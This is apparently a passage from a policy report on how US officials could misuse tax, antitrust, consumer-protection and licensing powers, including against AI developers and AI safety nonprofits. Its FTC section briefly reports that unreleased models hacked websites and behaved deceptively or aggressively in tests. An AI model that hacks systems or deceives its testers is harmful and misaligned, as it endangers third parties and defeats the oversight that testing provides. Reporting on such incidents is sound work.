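In October 2017, more than seven years after the IRS set aside the first applications, the government settled two lawsuits. The IRS apologized to one set of conservative groups and agreed to pay $3.5 million in a class action representing several hundred others. Most likely, overworked staff used political names as a shortcut and their managers failed to stop them, but whether anyone meant harm made little difference to the groups that had waited.

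### Harvard and the nonprofit investigations

In the Harvard case, the president stated his motive himself. In spring 2025 Trump wrote that "Perhaps Harvard should lose its Tax Exempt Status" if it kept promoting what he described as political and ideological sickness, and in May he said the government was going to take the exemption away. He also objected to Harvard's diversity programmes and its handling of antisemitism. Those two objections could conceivably support a case under *Bob Jones*, but his complaint about the ideology Harvard promotes is an objection to speech.

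No revocation has become public. In a September 2026 letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), Wyden and his fellow Democrat Raphael Warnock cited the president's statements about Harvard but no IRS decision. The agency's chief executive, Frank Bisignano, a political appointee, had testified under oath earlier that year that it had "never" acted on such statements and that they had no influence on it. The law forbids the IRS to disclose even whether it is examining a taxpayer. This protects Harvard from a smear but would also hide a politically motivated audit, so outsiders have no good way to test his denial.

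Harvard has meanwhile lost money by more ordinary means. Cuts in federal research support and liabilities under the endowment tax far exceed its small operating surplus, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Stabilizes Finances With Strong Endowment Returns, Philanthropy* (2026). Congress raised that tax in 2025 for the richest universities. Legislators can also have a target in mind, but in this case they had to vote in public on a rate that applies to every university in the same bracket.

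The government has gone further with other nonprofits. In September 2025, after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, Trump signed NSPM-7, a memorandum on domestic terrorism and political violence. Attorney General Pam Bondi followed it in December with a memo ordering investigations of extremist groups, including their funding and possible tax crimes. CBS News' *FBI and IRS to investigate nonprofit groups for domestic terrorism links* reported in March 2026 that her memo describes domestic terrorists partly by their opinions, such as "opposition to law and immigration enforcement". By April, 15 IRS employees were working at the Justice Department on the effort, which focuses mainly on the left-leaning antifa movement, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Moves Workers to DOJ for Domestic Terrorism Task Force* (2026).

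The New York Times then obtained an internal memo showing that the IRS had opened at least four criminal investigations. The pages it saw don't identify the targets, and the cases' current status is unknown (Political Wire, *IRS Opens Criminal Probes Into Left-Wing Groups*, 2026). The memo also describes a review of the finances of people who had protested outside an immigration jail in Newark, including their records on the payment app Venmo (Walker, *The IRS Has Launched at Least 4 Criminal Probes Into Left-Wing Groups*, 2026). Walker calls the inquiries "questionable", which may prove right, but nobody can judge the four cases without knowing the suspects or the alleged crimes. The search through protesters' payments seems more troubling, because attending a demonstration isn't evidence of a tax offence.

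The New York Post reported in August 2026 that aides to Bessent were drafting a "blueprint" that could lead to George Soros's Open Society Foundations, the Southern Poverty Law Center and CAIR losing their tax-exempt status. Franey (2026), in *Trump admin set to target George Soros nonprofit, Southern Poverty Law Center*, relied on three unnamed sources and calculated that the three organizations would have owed about $165 million in tax for 2024, nearly all of it from the Soros network. According to the senators' letter, officials wanted to finish much of the work before the midterm elections. Revocation can take years, so an election deadline makes more sense if the aim was publicity. Doggett and Sewell (2026), two House Democrats, wrote to the IRS quoting one official's complaint about people "moving too slowly at the IRS". They added that the agency had left sixteen earlier questions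 unanswered for more than four months.

The administration says it is pursuing violence. A spokesperson for the IRS's criminal division told Fox News that it was working with the FBI to investigate those who "may be funding domestic terrorism or political violence". *Here's How the IRS Is Taking on the Networks Potentially Funding Antifa* (O'Neil, 2026) reports that Bessent claimed substantial progress in May. Such investigations have a legal basis, since a charity with a substantial illegal purpose doesn't qualify for exemption. Republicans also argue that such a large and lightly policed sector needs more scrutiny, and a lawyer for whistleblowers told Bloomberg Government that he had struggled for a decade to interest the IRS in cases against nonprofits. Republicans make accusations of targeting too. In April 2026, the Justice Department released a 200-page report alleging that the Biden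 administration had targeted religious nonprofits.

None of this explains why a search for the funders of violence should begin with groups' views on migration or capitalism. A neutral programme would start with violent acts and trace their funding, whether it came from the left or the right. The written directives are therefore better evidence of misuse than the unnamed sources, though a biased instruction doesn't prove that any particular investigation lacks merit. Section 7217 may not cover the directives either. NSPM-7 concerns a category of groups rather than a particular taxpayer, Attorney General Bondi was the one cabinet member exempt from the section, and a money-laundering inquiry arguably isn't about tax liability.

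A charity that suspects bias can sue, but it is unlikely to win. A claim of selective enforcement requires proof that the IRS generally left similar organisations alone and that it chose this one for an impermissible reason, such as its speech. The first part is very hard to prove because other taxpayers' records are confidential. Challenging a summons is somewhat more promising, since the Supreme Court held in 2014 that a taxpayer may question IRS officials about their reasons if specific facts, which might include a president's public posts, suggest bad faith.

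Protect Democracy has sued the Treasury and the IRS over the alleged use of the tax code against political opponents. In Congress, Doggett and Sewell introduced the Protecting the Rights of Organizations Fairly (PROOF) Act in September 2026. According to Common Dreams, they say many safeguards in IRS examinations exist only in the agency's internal manual, which it can rewrite by memo without public comment. The bill aims to require by statute evidence and a fair process before a charity loses its tax-exempt status. That would help a charity facing revocation, but it would do less for one that loses its donors when news of an audit gets out.

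Republican proposals mostly concern disclosure. The IRS wants charities to report fraud or terrorism convictions among their leaders on the Form 990, according to CBS News' *IRS proposal would force nonprofits to disclose fraud or terrorism convictions*. Representative David Schweikert, a Republican who wants to rewrite the whole form, argues that fuller returns would help dispel suspicions of ideological targeting. A question that every charity must answer does leave officials less discretion than an audit, although they still decide what to do with the answers.

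### What the IRS could do about an AI developer

Most AI developers are taxable companies with no exemption to lose. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, which pays tax like any other business. Revoking tax-exempt status can affect the OpenAI Foundation and the charities that study, test and criticize developers, including METR and the Future of Life Institute.

If the IRS revoked the OpenAI Foundation's tax exemption, the foundation would generally owe no tax on its stake in the company, which makes up most of its wealth, until it sold shares. If it sold $1 billion of shares that had cost it almost nothing, it would owe about $210 million before deductions, money it could otherwise have given away. It would still own the rest of its stake and appoint the company's directors. ICNL notes that the IRS can't shut down or control an organisation, even after revocation. The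 company could therefore keep breaking whatever promise had prompted the case, while the foundation, which is meant to guard that promise, would have less to spend. State officials oversee charitable assets under different laws and have more direct remedies.

The threat of revocation might still do some good. A board that feared losing a fifth of its future proceeds might press the company harder on safety, and the IRS can settle an audit through a closing agreement in which a charity promises specific changes and keeps its exemption. But this works only if the broken commitment matters under tax law, which requires a charity to pursue its exempt purpose and avoid enriching insiders. Whether its subsidiary ran a promised safety test bears only indirectly on those requirements. To connect the two, an examiner would have to decide how much testing a charitable purpose requires, which tax examiners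 have no particular competence to do.

| IRS measure | Who bears the cost | Probable effect at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Closing agreement | The foundation, on the terms it accepts | Could change its governance, but the IRS must keep the terms confidential |
| Excise tax on excess benefits | The insider who received them | Discourages self-dealing; little bearing on model safety |
| Reclassification as a private foundation | The foundation | Could force it to reduce its stake in the company |
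| Revocation | The foundation and those it funds | Less money for grants; the company's promises stay as they were |

Reclassifying a charity as a private foundation might weaken its control over an AI developer more than revoking its tax exemption would, even though the charity would stay exempt and officials could present the change as a technical correction. A private foundation and its insiders together generally may not own more than 20% of a business's voting stock. The OpenAI Foundation held about 26% of the company after its restructuring in October 2025, but OpenAI's nonprofit has traditionally filed as a public charity, and the limit doesn't apply to public charities. If the IRS reclassified it as a private foundation and no exception applied, it might have to sell shares or give up votes.

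The excise tax is the best fit for the one prominent complaint so far, in which the Midas Project objected to Sam Altman's position on both sides of the organisation. Holding two roles isn't a violation in itself, but if an insider did take an excessive benefit, the tax would fall on that person rather than the charity. It's not publicly known whether the IRS acted on the complaint or has opened an inquiry into any other AI developer or AI safety nonprofit. Because such matters are confidential, the lack of an announcement is poor evidence either way.

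The safety nonprofits are more exposed than the foundation. Anybody can complain to the IRS about them, including a company they have criticized, and some of their ordinary work could give a complaint a legal basis. They argue for legislation, so an examiner can ask whether they have exceeded the lobbying limits. Some share staff with an affiliated lobbying group, as the Center for AI Safety does with its Action Fund. Protect Democracy lists shared expenses and transfers between affiliates among the things the IRS may examine. A 1975 IRS ruling denies exemption to an antiwar organization that sponsored civil disobedience. A group that organized people to block the doors of an AI company could be denied exemption for the same reason, whatever the merits of its cause.

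Small nonprofits, such as AI evaluators, are also less able to wait out a dispute over their tax-exempt status. The OpenAI Foundation could easily pay lawyers through an audit, an appeal and a trial. An evaluator with a few dozen staff may depend on a handful of large funders, and some funders would pause their grants on hearing of an audit. If the evaluator loses its status, a private foundation that wants to keep supporting it must take on extra duties to monitor how it spends the money. During the dispute, the developers it tests would keep operating with one fewer outsider checking their claims.

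## Antitrust and consumer protection

Antitrust and consumer-protection law apply to almost every company, including the AI developers that have no tax exemption to lose.

### Where officials can apply pressure

The FTC often investigates by sending a civil investigative demand, which by statute must state the conduct under investigation and the law it may violate. A company that objects has to petition the commission first, so the commissioners rule on their own agency's demand. If they reject the petition, the company can still refuse to comply, because only a federal court can enforce the demand. But the company normally can't get a court to review the demand until the FTC sues to enforce it, which may never happen. Meanwhile, the company pays lawyers to collect documents and may have to warn investors.

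Companies planning a merger above a certain size must notify both the FTC and the Justice Department, one of which reviews the deal. *Political Influence and Merger Antitrust Reviews* (Mehta, Srinivasan and Zhao, 2017) describes the stages. The reviewing agency has 30 days to examine the filing. It can end the waiting period early, let it expire, or ask for more information, which adds at least another 30 days. It then clears the merger, clears it with conditions, or tries to block it. Delay alone can end a deal if the financing runs out, so an official can do harm just by asking for more information.

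Officials have the most freedom when they decide whether to sue, since courts rarely review a decision not to. In antitrust, states and injured competitors can still sue a company that federal officials leave alone. But private parties can't sue under Section 5 of the FTC Act, the main federal ban on deceiving customers, so if the FTC leaves a friendly firm alone, nobody else can enforce that section.

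Settlements get uneven scrutiny. A judge must approve a consent decree that ends a Justice Department antitrust suit. The FTC usually settles through its own administrative orders, which it publishes for comment but does not need a judge to approve. Either agency can close an investigation without a court's approval.

### How a safety promise becomes enforceable

Section 5 bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under a policy statement the FTC issued in 1983, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone.

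Since the late 1990s, the FTC has used this rule against broken privacy promises. No federal law required most websites to have a privacy policy, but the FTC could bring a case against a company that published one and ignored it. Facebook accepted an FTC order in 2012 over claims that it had misled users about their privacy, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle allegations that it had violated the order.

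The FTC could allege deception when a developer breaks a safety promise, even if no statute required what the developer promised. Suppose a developer tells business customers that outside experts test every model for its ability to assist cyberattacks, then skips the tests to meet a launch date. The claim is specific and false, and it could reasonably matter to a customer choosing between suppliers.

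Deception would be harder to prove for most published commitments. Developers often write that they "aim" or "expect" to do something, which is difficult to prove false. They may address a policy to governments and researchers, who don't base purchases on it. A company that openly withdraws a pledge before acting against it has probably not deceived later customers. The people a dangerous model would hurt may also be non-customers who never read the policy. To address harm to them, the FTC would have to rely on the ban on unfair practices, which requires a substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

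The penalties also depend heavily on whether a company is already under an FTC order. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its main route to recovering customers' money in federal court. The usual result is an order, often lasting 20 years, with fines of more than $50,000 for each later violation. In the deterrence formula, S is therefore small for the first broken promise and potentially enormous afterwards. A company under an order must also keep reporting to the commission, which gives officials many more chances to find fault.

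Enforcing voluntary promises can discourage companies from making them. A developer that publishes a detailed safety policy gives the FTC dozens of statements to check, whereas one that publishes a vague policy gives it almost none. The FTC still shouldn't tolerate false claims, but this disincentive means that deception law works best alongside a rule requiring every developer to publish certain facts.

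The word "deceptive" is also open to political interpretation. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the FTC to explain when the ban on deception overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs. On a broad reading, officials could call a safeguard against biased answers deceptive, while another administration might call the lack of one unfair. That same month, the FTC set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, a maker of AI writing software, citing the president's AI policy. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had objected to the case on legal grounds in 2024. The commission also published its reasons for setting the order aside, whereas most decisions to go easy on a company leave less of a record.

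### ITT and the Tunney Act

The requirement that a judge approve antitrust consent decrees grew out of a scandal under President Nixon. In 1971 the Justice Department let the conglomerate ITT keep the Hartford Fire Insurance Company if it sold several smaller subsidiaries. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026) recounts that the settlement came up the next year at the Senate hearings on Richard Kleindienst's nomination as attorney general. ITT had supposedly offered to help finance the 1972 Republican convention in return for the settlement.

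In April 1971, Nixon telephoned Kleindienst and ordered him to drop an appeal in a related ITT case, threatening to fire the Justice Department's antitrust chief. Kleindienst later told senators that the White House had not interfered, and in 1974 he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour for failing to answer them fully. Nobody proved that ITT had bought the settlement, and the department had ordinary reasons to avoid a risky trial.

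Senator John Tunney responded with a law to open such settlements to public scrutiny. Under the Tunney Act of 1974, the Justice Department must publish a proposed decree at least 60 days before it takes effect, explain its effect on competition and describe the alternatives it "actually considered". The company must disclose its contacts with federal officials about the settlement, except those between its lawyers in the case and the department. The judge must then decide whether the decree is in the public interest. Congress strengthened the act in 2004, after some courts had said they could reject only settlements that made a mockery of the judicial function.

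The act addresses a suspiciously lenient settlement. It does nothing about an investigation that officials should never have opened.

### Carmakers and cannabis companies

In July 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to meet stricter emissions standards than the Trump administration wanted. Trump attacked the carmakers on Twitter in August. By the end of the month the Justice Department's Antitrust Division had written to all four to ask whether they had broken the law by agreeing among themselves.

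The investigation raised a real legal question, because competitors that jointly decide what kind of product to sell may be restraining trade. But the carmakers had negotiated with a state government, and antitrust law gives companies considerable protection when they petition a government or follow its rules. The department closed the inquiry in February 2020 without bringing a case. The arrangement survived, and the four companies and Volvo signed binding agreements with California that August, but the investigation may have discouraged other carmakers from joining while it lasted.

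John Elias, a career official in the division, told the House Judiciary Committee in June 2020 that the division's political leaders had ordered staff to start work on the inquiry the day after Trump's tweets. Elias also described ten full reviews of cannabis company mergers, which made up 29% of the division's full merger investigations in fiscal year 2019. According to Elias, staff saw little threat to competition, and Attorney General William Barr ordered the reviews because he disliked the industry.

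The department rejected both accusations. Makan Delrahim, the head of the division, denied that the tweets had prompted the carmaker inquiry. The department's ethics office found the cannabis reviews reasonable because the industry was new and unfamiliar. It added that even if Barr disliked the industry, that would not have broken any law or policy.

If the ethics office was right, an attorney general who dislikes an industry can put its mergers through months of review, as long as the staff can name a market they don't yet understand. AI is also new, and its markets change quickly, so officials could justify reviewing almost any AI merger in the same way. Elias's testimony, however, was one official's account, and the timing of the carmaker inquiry suggests a political motive but doesn't prove one. Neither episode led to a ruling on motive, because no company took the department to court.

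### Media Matters and the FTC

Media Matters for America, a left-leaning nonprofit that monitors the press, did go to court. In November 2023 it reported that advertisements on X, Elon Musk's social network, were appearing next to antisemitic posts. Musk promised a "thermonuclear" lawsuit, and X sued. Two state attorneys general demanded records from the group until federal courts stopped them. In May 2025 the FTC also demanded records on the group's finances, editorial methods and communications with organisations that rate websites for misinformation.

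Under the FTC's antitrust theory, competing advertisers may not collude to boycott a publisher. In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, Ferguson wrote that the FTC was investigating whether advertisers and agencies had done so by using shared lists of unsuitable websites. Media Matters was one of 17 organisations that had received demands. The FTC issued the demand under a general resolution on collusion that the commission had adopted in July 2022, when Democrats controlled it. Officials had written a broad authorisation for their own use, and it remained available to a successor with different targets.

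Media Matters sued in June 2025, alleging that the FTC was punishing it for its reporting. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand on August 15, finding that the group would probably prove that the FTC would not have issued it without a retaliatory motive. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a right-leaning free-market advocacy group, called it "almost unheard of" for a federal court to block an agency's demand before the agency tries to enforce it.

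The FTC asked the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to suspend that ruling, and the court refused by two votes to one in *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025). Under the test set out in that decision, a retaliation claim requires that the target engaged in protected speech, that the government did something that would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again, and that the speech caused the government's action. At that stage the FTC contested only causation.

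The majority inferred the cause from several facts together:

- The demand followed two years of lawsuits and investigations against the group, most of which courts had already blocked.
- It was very broad, asked about editorial decisions, and omitted the explanation that the statute requires. The FTC added one seven weeks later, after Media Matters had sued.
- Ferguson, while seeking the chairmanship, had promised to stand up to "the radical left" and to investigate advertiser boycotts.
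- Ferguson had hired three people who had publicly criticized Media Matters by name.

Judge Justin Walker objected in his dissent that the article never mentioned the FTC, that it was 18 months old when the demand arrived, and that no decision-maker at the agency had said anything about Media Matters before the investigation. These are fair objections, and the 16 other demands also support the FTC's case. But the commission didn't show that those demands were as broad as this one, or argue that it would have sent this one anyway. The majority stressed that the facts were unusual and its finding was provisional.

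The court never reached a final decision. A week after oral argument in April 2026, the FTC asked to end its appeal because it had withdrawn the demand, and the court dismissed the appeal on May 4, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026). Media Matters (2026) says that the FTC also agreed in a binding settlement not to issue a similar demand and stated in writing that the group was not a target. The group called this a "complete and total victory", but the victory took almost a year. In sworn statements to the court, the group's staff described losing partners and dropping a story about the FTC.

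Days before the appeal ended, the Supreme Court ruled for an anti-abortion pregnancy center in a separate subpoena dispute. Media Matters argued that the decision confirmed its right to sue early (Dreid, 2026, *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win*). A rule that helps both organisations is valuable because it doesn't depend on which party is in office, but it may still be hard to use. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, is also challenging the FTC over an investigation and a merger settlement. Appeals judges asked its lawyer what harm these had caused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*.

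### HPE and Juniper

In January 2025 the Justice Department sued to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) from buying Juniper Networks for $14 billion. The two companies were the second- and third-largest American suppliers of wireless networks for large organisations. The department settled less than two weeks before the trial, and HPE agreed to sell its Instant On product line and license some of Juniper's software to a competitor. Reports of improper lobbying followed, and a group of Democratic state attorneys general persuaded the court to let them investigate how the settlement was reached.

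They obtained documents and sworn testimony showing that HPE had hired three well-connected advisers. William Levi had helped pick candidates for senior posts in the department. Mike Davis was the outside adviser whose contacts with Ferguson the judges had noted in the Media Matters case. HPE offered an "Invest in America" plan that included more than $70 billion of spending, which had nothing to do with competition in wireless networks. The antitrust staff rejected HPE's proposals as inadequate and wanted it to sell Juniper's whole wireless business. HPE then bypassed the staff and went to the department's chief of staff, Chad Mizelle, and the acting associate attorney general, Stanley Woodward, and had a deal in under three weeks. HPE also supplied a draft of the statement in which the government was supposed to explain the settlement to the public.

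Roger Alford, then a deputy in the Antitrust Division, testified that its head, Gail Slater, said Davis had threatened to "destroy" her job if she didn't approve the settlement. His testimony is second-hand, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that neither HPE nor the government meaningfully contested the states' account of the settlement process as a whole. The department fired Alford and a colleague, William Rinner, for what it called insubordination. Slater resigned in February 2026.

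Judge Casey Pitts found two violations of the Tunney Act. First, HPE had not disclosed meetings with officials at the CIA and the Pentagon, or one adviser's conversations with Mizelle and Woodward. Second, the government had told the public that its only alternative was a full trial, although it had also considered wider sales, the investment plan and a promise not to raise prices. Pitts excused both violations because the states had since uncovered the missing information.

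Pitts approved the settlement on August 12, 2026. He reasoned that under the act, a court can't reject a decree solely because of how officials negotiated it and has to look mainly at its effect on competition. Instant On had about 0.1% of the market, so selling it would do little to replace Juniper. But Pitts reasoned that if he refused the settlement, the government might lose at trial or drop the case, which it could do without his permission, and the merger would then go ahead with no conditions.

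The government's case had weaknesses. The combined company would have had about 27% of the market, below the 30% at which courts generally presume a merger unlawful. But the antitrust agencies also measure concentration by adding up the squares of each firm's market share, and they presume harm when a merger raises this index by more than 100 points, to above 1,800. Even on HPE's figures, this merger raised it by 331 points, to 3,364. Some staff may have advised against suing. HPE's explanation for appealing to the staff's superiors is also partly plausible. It said the staff had sent mixed signals and ignored the deal's benefits for national security. The investment plan did not appear in the final decree, and HPE denies any side deal.

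None of that required hidden meetings or the firing of officials who objected. The case shows that the Tunney Act can expose favouritism but can't do much to stop it. If a judge must compare a weak settlement with no settlement, officials willing to abandon a case can get approval for almost any concession from the company. Disclosure here also depended on outsiders with lawyers, money and several months to spare. By the time Pitts ruled, HPE had owned Juniper for more than a year. The states can still sue to undo the merger, but that would be harder now that the companies have begun to combine.

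### Does political influence show up across many mergers?

Scandals are a poor guide to how often political influence works, because people investigate the cases that already look bad. Mehta and colleagues partly avoided this problem by studying a large set of mergers that the antitrust agencies were legally required to review.

Mehta and colleagues studied American deals between listed companies from 1998 to 2010, recording whether each company was headquartered in the state or district of a member of the House or Senate judiciary committees, which oversee the antitrust agencies. They published the study in 2020, but the figures here come from their 2017 draft.

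Among the mergers most likely to harm competition, a one-standard-deviation rise in the seniority of the buyer's representatives on those committees was associated with a 12.1% higher probability of early clearance and a review 4.2% (5.8 days) shorter. For target companies, the same rise was associated with an 8.1% lower probability of early clearance and a review 3.6 days longer. But well-represented targets got quicker reviews when they wanted the merger and slower ones when they were resisting a hostile bid, which suggests that the politicians were serving the companies' wishes and not simply protecting local jobs.

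Two checks make a causal reading more plausible. When committee membership changed for reasons unrelated to the merger, outcomes changed too. Seats on other powerful committees, which had no authority over the antitrust agencies, made no detectable difference. The study also found that buyers increased their lobbying by 46% and targets by 28% in the year of a merger, and that lobbying and political donations were associated with more favourable reviews.

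The effects are modest, and a few days' difference would not decide most deals. The study can't show that any particular politician intervened, or that a favoured merger should have failed. It leaves out deals that companies abandoned before the review ended, which could include those that political opposition damaged most. It also measures the influence of Congress, not the White House, and stops in 2010. Still, it covers administrations of both parties and suggests that mild favouritism was part of ordinary merger review well before the recent scandals.

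### The FTC's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC began its current investigation of AI companies in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The investigation became public on September 30, and the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents two weeks later.

The FTC's legal grounds look sound. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively or aggressively in tests. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, noted that some of the security incidents under scrutiny had not been disclosed before. If a company advertised strong safeguards while it knew of such failures, customers may have a real complaint. An investigator would ask for marketing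 materials alongside incident records to compare what the company claimed with what it did. But an incident during testing doesn't by itself prove deception, since a company can describe its safeguards honestly and still suffer a failure.

There are also reasons to watch for a political motive. Ferguson, whose public statements counted against the FTC in the Media Matters case, co-chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force, a new body on AI. The week before the demands went out, that body responded to Anthropic's alleged misuse of government systems by ordering the whole industry to report incidents immediately. Ferguson therefore helps run a White House initiative on these companies while leading the agency that is investigating them, and the president has tightened his control over that agency. Curi reported that the demands for testimony from Anthropic's executives arrived on October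 26, the day the company began pitching its shares to investors.

The public evidence of retaliation is much weaker than it was for Media Matters. Anthropic is not the only target, and the requests concern products and security, not journalism or political views. Curi reports that Ferguson thinks companies shouldn't release unsafe AI systems, but that is a policy position and doesn't show hostility to a particular firm. The timing of the testimony demands could be a coincidence, or investigators may want to quickly check the claims a company is making as it prepares to sell shares. A judge has found that the Pentagon retaliated against Anthropic, but that finding doesn't establish another agency's motive.

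This assessment could change. It would be a bad sign if the FTC asked for Anthropic's communications with journalists or legislators, or if it ignored similar incidents at companies closer to the White House. A settlement covering a developer's political positions or investment in favoured states would be worse. If the FTC instead identifies specific false claims and seeks similar remedies from every company that made them, it will have used section 5 as reformers hoped.

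Even when inquiries are neutral, the most candid developer may face the most questions if officials learn of incidents mainly from companies' own reports. The FTC could reduce that risk by treating prompt disclosure as a reason for leniency and publishing the policy in advance, so that the same leniency is available to every company.

### Agreements between developers to limit themselves

No developer wants to stop alone while its competitors carry on, but several that have weakened their pledges to pause might accept a limit that binds them all. A developer acting alone can delay a product for almost any reason, but competitors that agree to delay their products may violate section 1 of the Sherman Act, the 1890 statute that forbids agreements in restraint of trade.

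A good motive is not a complete defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that Congress had already chosen competition and that an industry could not replace that choice with its own judgment about safety. One reason for this strictness is that a joint promise to go slowly can protect the public but can also spare companies the expense of competing to make a safer product. In 1969, for example, the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of agreeing for years to hold back devices that reduced pollution, and the companies settled.

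Not every joint commitment carries the same risk. The table gives a rough assessment under American case law.

| What developers agree to do | Antitrust risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share reports of security incidents | Low | Each company still decides what to sell, provided they don't discuss prices or launch dates |
| Use the same safety tests | Low to moderate | Common standards can help buyers, but members could design a test to shut out a competitor |
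| Withhold models above a set capability until they pass | Moderate to high | Customers get fewer products, or get them later |
| Refuse to deal with developers that don't join | High | It resembles a group boycott |

The carmakers' experience shows how an official could exploit that uncertainty. Their agreement with California went against the president's policy, and the department opened an inquiry within weeks. AI developers could face the same treatment if they accepted a joint limit over the objections of a government eager for faster progress. An investigation alone might make a nervous developer withdraw, and a limit that depends on everyone's participation could then collapse.

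Government approval offers companies less protection from antitrust law than it seems to. Technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord on AI at the White House on September 29, 2026, one day before the FTC's investigation became public, according to *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026). Whether such an accord raises an antitrust problem depends on what the companies agreed to do, but signing it at the White House does not exempt them from the Sherman Act. When oil companies argued in 1940 that federal officials had known of their scheme to support prices, the Supreme Court answered that tacit approval conferred no immunity. Private plaintiffs can generally sue for triple damages for four years after an injury, and a new administration could bring its own case against the companies over an agreement that the previous president encouraged.

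Developers can ask for more formal protection. The Justice Department issues business review letters, in which it states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement, but it reserves the right to bring a challenge later. The Defense Production Act provides an antitrust defence for certain voluntary agreements that the government has approved. Both routes leave the decision to officials, who could approve a plan from friendly companies and leave a similar one from critics unanswered. General guidance would be harder to misuse, but in December 2024 the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Ferguson, then in the minority at the FTC, opposed the withdrawal.

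A statute would be safer than any of these. If Congress sets the limit, developers can obey it without making agreements with each other, and antitrust law generally protects companies that lobby together for such a law. If Congress prefers a voluntary arrangement, it could exempt narrowly defined safety agreements from antitrust law, require participants to publish the terms, and require that any developer willing to comply be allowed to join. Officials would then have little opportunity to choose which companies may cooperate.

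## Licences and export permission

An official who controls a licence can stop a company by not acting on its application, whereas an antitrust official must eventually persuade a judge or reach a settlement.

### Permission and punishment

If a law punishes conduct afterwards, a company can act on its own reading of the rules, and the government has to find a breach and prove it. Under a licensing law, the company usually has to prove that it complies. It also cannot sell until officials grant the licence, so they can block a sale by doing nothing.

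Waiting for permission penalizes a developer even if an official eventually grants it without conditions. Suppose a new AI model would earn $100 million a month for six months, until a better one replaces it. A three-month delay would cost the developer half that revenue. Because the official never refused permission, the developer may have no decision to appeal.

The developer also has to return to the same officials with its next model, whereas a company that fights a fine may never deal with them again. Suppose suing over a delay would recover $30 million in sales but raise the chance of a hold-up for each of the developer's next six releases by ten percentage points. If each hold-up costs $100 million, the lawsuit has an expected cost of $60 million, so even a developer with an excellent case would do better to drop it.

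In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), the Supreme Court considered an Ohio city's ordinance that required newspapers to get annual permits for their vending racks on public property and gave the mayor almost unlimited discretion to refuse. By four votes to three, the Court let a newspaper challenge the ordinance without first applying for a permit. The majority reasoned that a newspaper that needs the mayor's approval every year may soften its coverage, and that nobody could detect this from the permits the mayor granted. The dissenters replied that the newspaper had no right to put racks on city property.

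The case for requiring permission is still strong when a mistake would be irreversible. In 1937 a liquid medicine that nobody had tested for toxicity killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes similar approval for the most capable AI models, based mainly on how the United States certifies aircraft. The regulator and the developer would draw up the requirements for release while the model was in training, and the developer would run experiments to show that the model met each one. Setting the requirements early would make it harder for an official to invent a new one on the day of release.

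A deadline can also limit delay. The 1938 drug law gave regulators 60 days to object to a new drug, and Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly abroad. A short deadline protects applicants from a hostile official, but it can let a dangerous product through if the agency runs out of time. This trade-off is harder for AI because, as *Certified Safe* concedes, nobody yet has a complete list of requirements or reliable experiments to test them. Officials have to use their own judgement where the list is incomplete.

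### Broadcast licences

US television stations need a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which renews licences on the basis of "public interest, convenience, and necessity". In September 1972, while the Washington Post was investigating Watergate, a White House tape recorded President Nixon predicting "damnable, damnable problems" for the paper. He said that the Post owned a television station and would have to get its licence renewed.

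A few months later, rival applicants asked the FCC for the licences of the Post's two Florida stations, in Jacksonville and Miami. Some had ties to Nixon, including the finance chairman of his Florida campaign. The Post kept both licences, but its publisher, Katharine Graham, wrote in her memoir *Personal History* (1997) that the defence took two and a half years and cost more than $1 million. The company's share price fell by more than half, although the stock market was also falling. Nobody proved that the White House had organised the challenges. The law allowed outsiders to file competing applications, so Nixon's supporters could impose these costs without an order from any official.

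In September 2025, the comedian Jimmy Kimmel angered conservatives with remarks on ABC about the man accused of killing Charlie Kirk. Two days later the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, told a podcast host, "We can do this the easy way or the hard way", and said the FCC would have more work to do if companies did not act on Kimmel. Within hours Nexstar said its many ABC-affiliated stations would stop airing Kimmel's show. Nexstar was then asking the FCC to approve its $6.2 billion takeover of another station owner, Tegna. ABC suspended the show the same day and brought it back six days later.

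Carr denied threatening anyone's licence and said the companies had made their own business decisions. That may be true, since station owners can object to a joke without pressure from a regulator. But Nexstar needed the FCC's consent for its takeover, so it had a reason to please Carr whatever he intended. In January 2025 Carr had also revived complaints about ABC, CBS and NBC stations that his predecessor had dismissed, but he did not revive one against a Fox station. The Fox complaint concerned false claims about the 2020 election, so the cases were not identical, but the difference in treatment suggests favouritism more strongly than the podcast remark alone does.

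The FCC did not have to revoke a licence in either episode. The Communications Act bars the agency from censoring broadcasts, but when a company gives in to a remark, there is no order for a court to review.

### Pressure through licensed companies

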